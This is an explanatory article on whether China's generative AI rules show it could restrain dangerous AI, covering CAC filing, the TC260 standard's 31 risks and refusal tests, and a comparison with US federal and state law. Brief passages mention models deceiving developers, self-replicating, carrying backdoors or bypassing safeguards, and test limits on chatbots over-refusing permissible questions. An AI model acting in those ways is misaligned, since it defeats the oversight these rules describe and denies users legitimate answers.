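# Does China's regulation of generative AI show that it could and would restrain dangerous AI capabilities?

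## What is the argument, and who makes China's AI rules?

China was the first major country to write rules specifically for generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures) came into force on 15 August 2023. These measures and older rules on algorithms require many companies to register their algorithms with the state and pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises what people in China can read and post online.

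Outside China, some people who fear catastrophic AI accidents or misuse cite the rules as evidence that Beijing can restrain its developers and might join other governments in restraining the most capable systems. Others answer that the rules serve censorship and are not evidence of either.

### The argument of April 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among those who objected that a pause would only benefit China. On 11 April the CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules. The draft required generated content to embody "core socialist values", training data and output to be true and accurate, and providers to undergo a security assessment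 before serving the public. The same day, Meyer (2023), in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, linked the draft to the pause debate, noting that China was limiting itself in the field where Schmidt expected it to benefit from other countries' restraint.

Ezra Klein gave the argument its best-known form a few days later in a New York Times column. He wrote that the Chinese rules were "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining", and this made him doubt that America was in a race with China to develop advanced AI. Robert Wright drew on Klein's sentence in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay against the "Because China" answer to proposals for regulation. His example of that answer was a Microsoft executive who had told a Vox reporter that Chinese institutions would not slow down simply because American ones chose to. Wright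 replied that China was already going slowly in some respects, for reasons of its own. Its leaders prize social stability, and AI could help small groups organise dissent, overwhelm censors or break into infrastructure. He added that, whatever China did, America would have lost the rivalry if unregulated AI threw American society into disorder while China stayed intact.

After the final rules came out, the legal scholars Abiri and Huang (2023) argued in *A Red Flag?* that the Generative AI Measures were a deliberate slowdown, chosen mainly for domestic political reasons, which could ease an international "race to the bottom" and give other countries time to think. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded more narrowly from the draft that Beijing doubted that geopolitical rivalry required unbridled development of generative AI.

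These writers support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The first is that American regulation is not futile, because Chinese developers carry burdens too. China's motive hardly matters for this conclusion, since a company that spends three months building political filters has lost three months whatever the filters are for. The second is that Beijing would hold back a model because it was dangerous. Klein and Wright mostly needed the first conclusion, but people who hope for an agreement on advanced AI need the second, which takes much more evidence.

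Klein, Wright and Meyer were also all writing about a draft, and the CAC's final text was significantly less restrictive, as Sheehan (2023) notes in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. According to Abiri and Huang, the CAC replaced absolute demands for accuracy with duties to improve it, and dropped a requirement that users give their real names. Abiri and Huang still saw the remaining rules as causing a slowdown.

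### The reply

The case against the ambitious conclusion depends on what "safety" means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and in the rules on generative AI it refers largely to content security, which means keeping a model's training data and outputs free of material that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China. People worried about catastrophe are concerned with dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or self-replicating. A model that refuses every question about Taiwan's status may still explain how to culture a pathogen. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

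On this view, the rules are not evidence of how China would handle dangerous capabilities, because their purpose is to protect the Communist Party's control of information. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the first and overriding goal of China's AI regulation is to serve the Party's agenda, above all information control. The detailed standards support this view. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a security standard for generative AI that lists 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the 31 categories span content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability, with no heading for catastrophic misuse.

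The scope of the Generative AI Measures may be stronger evidence. A regulator worried about capabilities might start with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally meant a more capable model. The CAC instead required the security assessment for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". As Abiri and Huang point out, the Measures exempt organisations that do not offer generative AI to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any size and use it in-house without a CAC assessment under these rules, even though loss of control could begin there as easily as in a public chatbot.

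Wright had already conceded part of this. He wrote that the insecurity that leads Xi Jinping to constrain AI in the public's hands presumably also leads him to intensify AI work in government laboratories, so the rules may be a way to keep research under central control. Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) similarly observed that the rules govern what businesses do with AI, and that few people in the West expected them to restrain the Chinese government itself.

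Some versions of the reply go too far in claiming that the rules are all censorship. Sheehan traces parts of the earlier algorithm rules to public anger over the treatment of delivery workers and to worries about price discrimination, and he thinks many of the academics and officials involved are grappling with the same social problems as their counterparts abroad. But neither protections for delivery workers nor bans on separatist slogans test a model for bioweapons knowledge. The narrower claim, that the 2023 rules were not about dangerous capabilities, seems correct on a careful reading of the texts.

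The reply leaves open whether officials could use the same machinery for another purpose. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a forum post by a co-author of a paper on Chinese AI regulation, argues that they could. It argues that if the state can make companies prove their models are robust against 31 listed risks, it can also make them write safety policies and test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The post also reports that none of the leading Chinese companies had published such a policy.

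### Four premises

To get from the Chinese rules to the ambitious conclusion, one has to accept four claims:

1. China regulates generative AI more tightly than the United States does.
2. The Chinese state can enforce what it writes, which requires both power over developers and the technical ability to check their work. This is its capacity.
3. The rules address the relevant risks, or officials could turn them to those risks.
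4. Beijing would accept slower or weaker AI as the price of lower risk. This is its will.

The claims are separable because a strict text may go unenforced. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023 that a literal reading of the draft would all but prohibit deployment, while a loose reading would let through the content the CAC wanted to stop. Within days, Zhang (2023) asked in *China's New AI Regulations* whether anyone could enforce the draft.

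Capacity also depends on the task. A regulator needs authority to order a company to withdraw a chatbot, but it needs technical expertise to judge whether a model could run a cyberattack on its own. Sheehan relays an account of early meetings at which CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and no regulator can recall the copies. A state that controls every chatbot sold within its borders could therefore still be unable to contain a model whose weights are already public.

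A government that can restrain AI may not want to. The Party may sacrifice a lot to control information because its own survival is at stake, but refuse to make sacrifices to guard against a risk that it thinks is remote or that other countries would share. Leaders might also sincerely want to stop a dangerous model but have nobody who can recognise one. Restraint here means not building a model, not releasing it, or deliberately weakening it, because of what it could do. Filtering what a model says is different and usually requires less sacrifice.

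The ambitious conclusion needs all four claims to be true, so someone moderately confident in each should be much less confident in the conclusion. If they gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have about a 41 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why firm evidence for strict regulation is not enough to establish the conclusion.

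### Why the answer matters

For people worried about AI risk, much of the strategy depends on whether Beijing would reciprocate American restraint. If it would, an agreement to slow down or to test the most capable models is worth diplomatic effort. If it would not, American restraint mostly shrinks the American lead, and with it the time that could go to safety work before a rival catches up.

A rough calculation shows when American restraint is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that Beijing matches it, *G* the gain if both sides hold back and *L* the loss if only America does. Restraint is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). Someone who thinks losing the lead would be three times as bad as joint restraint would be good needs *p* to be above 75 per cent. If the weights are reversed, *p* only needs to be above 25 per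 cent. So two people can interpret the Chinese rules the same way and still disagree about policy. The calculation leaves out conditional offers, and proposing a deal that binds only if China signs is much less risky than stopping first.

Informed people defend both positions. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a conversation with Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, presents the view that Chinese officials and researchers are well aware of the risks and that international coordination is "quite possible". Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote the article "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe", and *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* suggests that restricting China's chip supply may make an AI disaster less likely.

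### Who writes the rules

Several organisations with different jobs make China's AI rules, and the CAC has the central role. According to Sheehan, it puts its chosen issues before the Party leadership, drafts the regulation and then brings in other ministries as co-signatories. In 2023 he doubted that it would keep the lead once regulation reached subjects such as frontier research (work on models at or near the highest level of capability of their time), because its main job is regulating online content.

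TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, turns broad duties into technical requirements. Companies help draft them. China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had contributed to the generative AI security standards.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecommunications and manufacturing. It co-signed the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and it supervises an influential think tank, the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology. Sheehan expected the ministry's role to grow as regulation moved towards industrial uses of AI.

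The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments. It therefore approaches AI chiefly as a source of growth, though it too co-signed the Generative AI Measures. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles foreign trade and administers export controls, including the catalogue of technologies that companies may not freely export.

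The texts that these bodies produce differ in force. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, pictures Chinese AI policy as layers running from binding regulations to softer measures. The kinds that matter most are these:

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and superior to everything below | Cybersecurity Law |
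| Departmental rule | The CAC or a ministry, often several jointly | Binding, but subordinate to laws | Generative AI Measures |
| Mandatory standard (code GB) | The national standards authorities, often from a TC260 draft | Companies must comply | Standard for labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | The same authorities | Voluntary in form | Security requirements for generative AI services |
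| Guidance document | TC260 and other bodies | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework |

A recommended standard becomes compulsory in practice when a regulator uses it to decide whether to grant an approval that companies need. China Media Project describes the security standards for generative AI this way, since a company must file its model with the CAC and the model must meet the standards. Guidance is not tied to an approval. This matters for the reply because when TC260 did eventually write about catastrophe, it did so in guidance that no company has to obey. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that this document, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, discusses both loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

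## What must a Chinese company do before it releases a chatbot?

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the CAC set up the filing procedure that makes voluntary standards compulsory in practice. It first covered the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds and online shops, and the CAC has since extended it to one new product after another. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the system with a British register of algorithms used in government. It classes the Chinese system as approval before release, because a company that launches a covered service without a filing number breaks the law. The procedure's Chinese name, *beian* ("filing"), suggests that a company merely puts information on record.

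### Five sets of rules

The Algorithm Recommendation Provisions, in force since March 2022, introduced the duty to file algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), written by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists the systems the provisions cover, including personalised feeds, search rankings and scheduling software. Providers must explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users switch personalisation off, and they must not charge people unreasonably different prices based on their shopping habits. Only services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that later rules reuse, have to file their algorithms and assess their security.

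In January 2023 the Deep Synthesis Provisions extended the filing requirement to tools that generate text, speech, music, images and virtual people. They also apply to "technical supporters", companies that supply these tools to consumer-facing businesses. A firm that sells voice cloning to a video app may therefore have to file even if the app's users have never heard of the firm. The Generative AI Measures followed in August 2023 and added rules on how companies train their models.

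The labelling rules of September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry a mark that people can see or hear and a machine-readable one in the file's metadata. The deep synthesis rules already required some labels, but the new rules and their accompanying mandatory standard specify the format. According to Pi and colleagues, regulators added labelling to the existing filing procedures instead of building a separate system.

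The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists their entry into force among the events of July. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must meet security requirements at every stage from deployment to shutdown and may not give users' interaction data to third parties.

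### What the Generative AI Measures require

In Digital Policy Alert's translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Article 1 lists the "healthy development" of generative AI as the first aim, followed by national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. Four later articles matter most to a company with a chatbot.

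Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Organisations that do not serve that public are exempt, which covers research and internal use. Han Kun (2023) singled out this exemption as a main feature of the final text. The rules also cover companies that sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, because Article 22 includes them in its definition of a provider (Library of Congress, 2023).

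Article 4 deals mainly with content. Its first clause requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It bans material that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information. The other four clauses would look familiar to a European or American lawyer. They require providers to take steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and business ethics, respect other people's health, reputation and privacy, and make their services more transparent, accurate and reliable.

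Under Article 7, providers must take training data and base models from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property, and need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. They must also take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A company can demonstrate most of this only if it kept records while collecting the data, so Article 7 affects its work long before it has a product.

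Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment under existing state provisions and file its algorithms under the 2022 rules before it releases a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from a 2018 regulation on forums, microblogs, chat rooms, livestreams and similar services, where it refers to a platform's power to spread opinions or bring people together for action. None of the AI rules defines it precisely. The draft covered every provider serving the public. The final wording looks narrower, but Pi and colleagues find that the filing requirement now applies to all public-facing AI services, including image generators and APIs, so the change has made little difference in practice.

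### Algorithm filing and generative AI service filing

Article 17 mentions a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but not the heavier procedure that has since developed for generative models, which Chinese officials and lawyers often call large-model filing. Pi and colleagues report that this procedure combines online forms with repeated consultations and tests at the local CAC office, and that this combination has no explicit basis in law. Large-model filing is the step that takes companies the most effort. Regulators developed it through practice, so they can probably change it without rewriting the Measures.

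A company that trains its own chatbot goes through both filings. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model can register it instead, which is a lighter process.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An algorithm used in a public service, or supplied to one | A generative service and the model behind it | A product that directly calls a model already on file |
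| Where the company applies | The CAC's online portal | The portal and the local CAC office, with the national CAC completing the filing | The local CAC office |
| What it submits | Company, algorithm and product details, with a self-assessment | The same kinds of information, plus a user agreement, annotation rules, keyword list, test questions and assessment report | Less material, mainly for the record |
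| Who tests | The company | The company or an assessor it hires, then the local CAC office | Nobody examines the substance in advance |

The algorithm filing includes the company's business licence, the identity papers of its legal representative and of the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a letter of commitment. The company also describes the algorithm and product, including how users reach each function, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors. The central document is a security self-assessment on a CAC template. The CAC has separate templates for seven types of algorithm. Those for recommendation systems focus on bias, manipulation and users' control over what they see, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

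Some local governments subsidize companies that register their algorithms. Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan per registered algorithm. Pi and colleagues take this as a sign that officials use filing to attract AI firms as well as to supervise them.

### The test standard and its 31 risks

The Measures do not specify how safe a model has to be. TC260 set numerical requirements in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded TC260-003 on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. According to its introduction,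 the standard supports filing, registration and testing.

Both texts define safety by the same 31 risks. TC260 in effect turned Article 4 of the Measures into a test, with the risks in five groups that follow the article's five clauses in order.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
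| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | None | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

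The keyword minimums show that the drafters gave the most weight to political and moral risks. The list must include at least 1,600 keywords for the eight risks in that group and at least 900 for the nine kinds of discrimination, but there is no minimum for commercial and personal risks. Because the whole list must contain at least 10,000 keywords, the company chooses most of them itself.

Suppose a Beijing start-up called Heron has trained a chatbot on Chinese and English text. Article 2 exempts the chatbot as long as only Heron's staff use it. But if Heron wants to release it, an assessor will examine how the company collected its data. Under the 2025 standard, Heron must check a random sample from each source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups,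 Heron may not use the source. The assessor also checks at least 1,000 items that Heron collected itself for timestamps and details of their origin, as well as the licences of open datasets and the contracts for purchased data.

The filtered training data must then pass two checks. In the first, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 per cent of them must be clean. In the second, software scans at least 10 per cent of the data, and 98 per cent of that must be clean.

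Heron next needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out the 31 risks, in every language and format its chatbot supports. The assessors put at least 1,000 of these to the model and judge the answers by hand. They put at least 1,000 others to it and judge those answers with keywords or classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories). In each test, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable, so Heron's model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

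A 10 per cent failure rate seems generous for a state so concerned about political content. One explanation is that the texts define model-generated content as the model's output before any processing. A commercial chatbot also checks what users type and can block an answer before it appears, so the public should see fewer bad answers than the assessors do.

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough. If Heron's model gave bad answers to 12 per cent of the whole bank, it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of passing on one sample. A model with a true failure rate of 8 per cent would fail by bad luck about 1 per cent of the time. The more serious problem is that the pass mark pools all the risks. Suppose Heron's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on promoting terrorism or extremism. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. The model could give an unacceptable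 answer to all 25, fail 75 other questions, and still reach 90 per cent, since neither text sets a separate pass mark for each risk.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

Heron could pass the content test with a chatbot that declined to discuss anything sensitive. TC260 anticipated this, and both texts require two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The second contains questions it should answer, with at least 20 on each listed subject. The subjects include China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

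The assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first bank and may refuse at most 5 per cent of those from the second, which allows up to 15 errors in each set of 300. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever somebody mentioned the Communist Party would very likely fail. The authorities want a chatbot that discusses Chinese history and politics but keeps to the permitted account, which is technically harder than blocking a list of words.

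In the 2024 document these percentages were part of the main requirements. The 2025 standard keeps the 90 per cent rule in its main text but moves the refusal percentages into an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that models refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. Regulators use the standard to judge filings, so a company would be unwise to assume that the new label gives it much freedom.

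### What changed in 2025

The 2025 standard kept most of the numbers in the 2024 document but changed other duties. Companies should now regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The standard also covers models that run on a phone or other device, which must carry their own keyword lists, keep safety logs and receive updates when they connect to a network. Under the 2024 document, providers were to suspend service, or take similar measures, when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets each provider set the threshold.

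The requirements of the 2025 standard also omit two provisions of the 2024 document. One barred companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, and the other required them to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure.

The general provisions of TC260-003 told providers to watch the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. They also asked providers to focus on the danger that AI could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the document set no questions, sample or pass mark for these dangers, and none of the 31 risks corresponds to them. The 2025 standard omits the passage from its requirements. TC260 may have thought that such subjects belonged in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

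### From test report to public listing

Heron can run the assessment itself or pay an outside firm to do it. Under TC260-003, the report gives a separate result for every provision, with supporting evidence. If Heron falls short on a provision, it has to explain why and describe how it plans to comply, or prove that another measure has the same effect. A report can conclude that Heron "partially" meets the requirements, but TC260-003 does not specify whether that is enough for approval. When a company assesses itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for its legality all have to sign the report, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

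Heron then submits the file to the Beijing office of the CAC, which can question the company, test the model and require changes. This is the least visible part of the process. Pi and colleagues worked from public documents and could not see how officials verify what companies submit, or whether they have the expertise to do so. Heron wrote its own question bank, so if officials mostly read its report, Heron decides how demanding the test is. Officials could catch failures that a pooled pass mark hides if they put their own difficult questions to the model.

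Beijing officials said in February 2026 that filings in the city now took two months on average, after they introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) adds that companies there had filed 216 large models, more than in any other part of the country. Less experienced offices may well be slower. Before filing, Heron also needs time to clean its data, write its test questions and retrain the model if it fails.

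Once the national CAC completes the filing, Heron receives a filing number and appears in a public list. It must display the model's name and number prominently in the product or on its details page. Some app stores refuse new AI apps without a number. An unfiled service risks removal and fines.

After launch, the standard calls for Heron to update its keyword list at least weekly and its question banks at least monthly, and to reassess the model after an important upgrade. Heron must report changes to its filed information within ten working days. It also has to employ enough monitoring staff for the chatbot's number of users, and their duties include keeping up with national policy.

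### Building on a model that is already on file

Most businesses that want a chatbot have no reason to train their own model. A travel agency, for example, might build an assistant that sends customers' questions to Heron's model, which Heron has already paid to train. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes the lighter route for such products in its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The travel agency registers its assistant with the local CAC office and shows users which filed model it uses, with either the model's filing number or the assistant's own launch number.

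This arrangement saves regulators work, because one examination of a model can cover hundreds of applications. It also gives them control over the supply of models. TC260-003 required any provider building on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one, which ruled out foreign models whose developers had not filed in China. The 2025 standard does not repeat this requirement, but only products that call a filed model can use the registration route. A company that called an unfiled model would have to put that model through the full procedure.

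### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications or functions built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. In September and October they added 133 services, including three that run on phones and one for human-like interaction, and 224 applications or functions. Two months earlier, the totals were 1,112 and 731, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

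MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 applications by the end of 2025, with 446 of the services filed that year. They filed another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, raising the monthly average from about 37 to about 50. The number of services has grown quickly despite any burden the procedure places on each company.

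These figures do not measure how many models or companies China has, a point also made in ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The number of algorithm filings is a separate count and much larger. In November 2025 Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm register, about 87 per cent of them for generative AI. Tencent had 33 entries and ByteDance 23, but three-quarters of the organisations had only one. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous abroad.

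Outsiders learn little from any single entry in the CAC's algorithm register. The CAC releases the register in batches of Word files that list each algorithm's name, type and purpose, the company and product behind it, and its filing number. It does not publish the technical documents or test results. Its notices on generative AI services count only completed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applicants failed or gave up.

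## Does China regulate AI more tightly than the United States?

China controls entry to the public market and the content of chatbots' answers more tightly than the United States does. Some American states require more of developers on catastrophic risk than China's Generative AI Measures do. Neither country limits the size of the models companies may train. The comparison was simpler when Klein made it in 2023, because America then had almost no law written for AI developers.

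### American law in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the closest the federal government has come to imposing a general duty on frontier developers. It required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a binding law on frontier models.

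Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which models' cyber abilities are advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

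On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and deployment, to have an internal team check those controls, and to accept audits and outside evaluations. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A new federal task force has 120 days to report on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force will consider whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

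Congress might still pass a binding law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two later split the draft into separate bills, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that no part of the package had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would also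 require developers to disclose any recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people, and to submit to audits of it.

In the United States, the binding duties come from the states for now. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would let developers choose whether to apply to have their models certified by private bodies that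 the state designates.

The federal government may override some state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous, though by June that effort had stalled in the courts. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than federal law does.

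### The duties compared

| | China | American states | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before public release | Security assessment and filing | None | None in law, but officials pressed companies in 2026 |
| Control of outputs | Test on 31 risks, most weight on political content; compulsory labels | Narrower rules, such as California's on watermarks | No general rules |
| Duties about catastrophic risk | None in the filing test; non-binding guidance | Large developers publish a plan and follow it | Voluntary commitments |
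| What triggers the duties | Influence on public opinion; no compute or revenue test | In California, 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Cyber ability, for a voluntary scheme |
| Incident reporting | Illegal content and illegal use; separate rules for cybersecurity incidents | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Voluntary |
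| Outside audit | Optional hired assessor, then the local CAC office | Illinois, from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders and suspension; fines under other laws | In California, up to $1 million per violation | None specific to frontier safety |
| Limits on training or internal use | Rules on training data; no cap on size; internal use exempt | No cap; California requires reports on risks from internal use | No cap |

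If Heron, the imaginary Beijing start-up with a new chatbot, moved to San Francisco, it could release the chatbot on the day it finished it, without a keyword list, a question bank or a filing number. SB 53 would not apply to Heron if it had trained the model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Heron would still have to obey privacy, copyright and consumer law, and a few Californian rules that resemble Chinese ones. Saxena mentions one that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and another on watermarks. But no American law would require Heron to test its chatbot's answers about separatism, and courts would almost certainly strike down such a law under the First Amendment.

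Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that Chinese rules classify risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. That explains why a small company with a popular chatbot is heavily regulated in China, while a large laboratory that serves no public customers faces almost no requirements under these rules. California's thresholds have roughly the opposite effect, since they exempt nearly every company and focus on the few whose models are most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

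Levy and Perl also claim that no major framework in China, Europe or America defines acceptable risk in numbers. They seem to be right about severe risks, but TC260's standard in China allows up to 10 per cent of answers in its content test to be bad. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be before a developer has to hold a model back. Each developer decides that in its own plan, and California can penalise it for breaking the plan but not for writing an undemanding one. Chinese companies have much less freedom because TC260 wrote both the test and the pass mark, but that test covers content rather than severe risks.

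The two countries' rules on incident reporting differ in the same way. Under Article 14 of the Generative AI Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. SB 53 covers events such as theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A Chinese company could comply with Article 14 without telling the CAC that its model had tried to deceive its engineers. Chinese regulators have since begun to write rules on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, so this gap may be narrowing.

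China has had the stronger requirement for outside scrutiny, though perhaps not the better one. The local CAC office can test a model before its public release. California requires no audit, but Illinois will from 2028. The Illinois auditors will examine plans for catastrophic risk, which CAC officials are not asked to do when they review a filing.

Penalties are harder to rank. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies. The CAC can suspend a service, which makes the company lose its customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give the Department of Homeland Security a comparable power to order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Companies that defied an emergency order could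 be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It was still in committee in late November.

Neither country caps the computing power used to train a model. Chinese rules restrict what goes into a training set, and export controls that Beijing proposed in 2026 contain a compute threshold, but a Chinese company may train with as much computing power as it can buy. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs but did not restrict them. Few rules in either country cover developers' internal use of their own models. California's SB 53 goes furthest, requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

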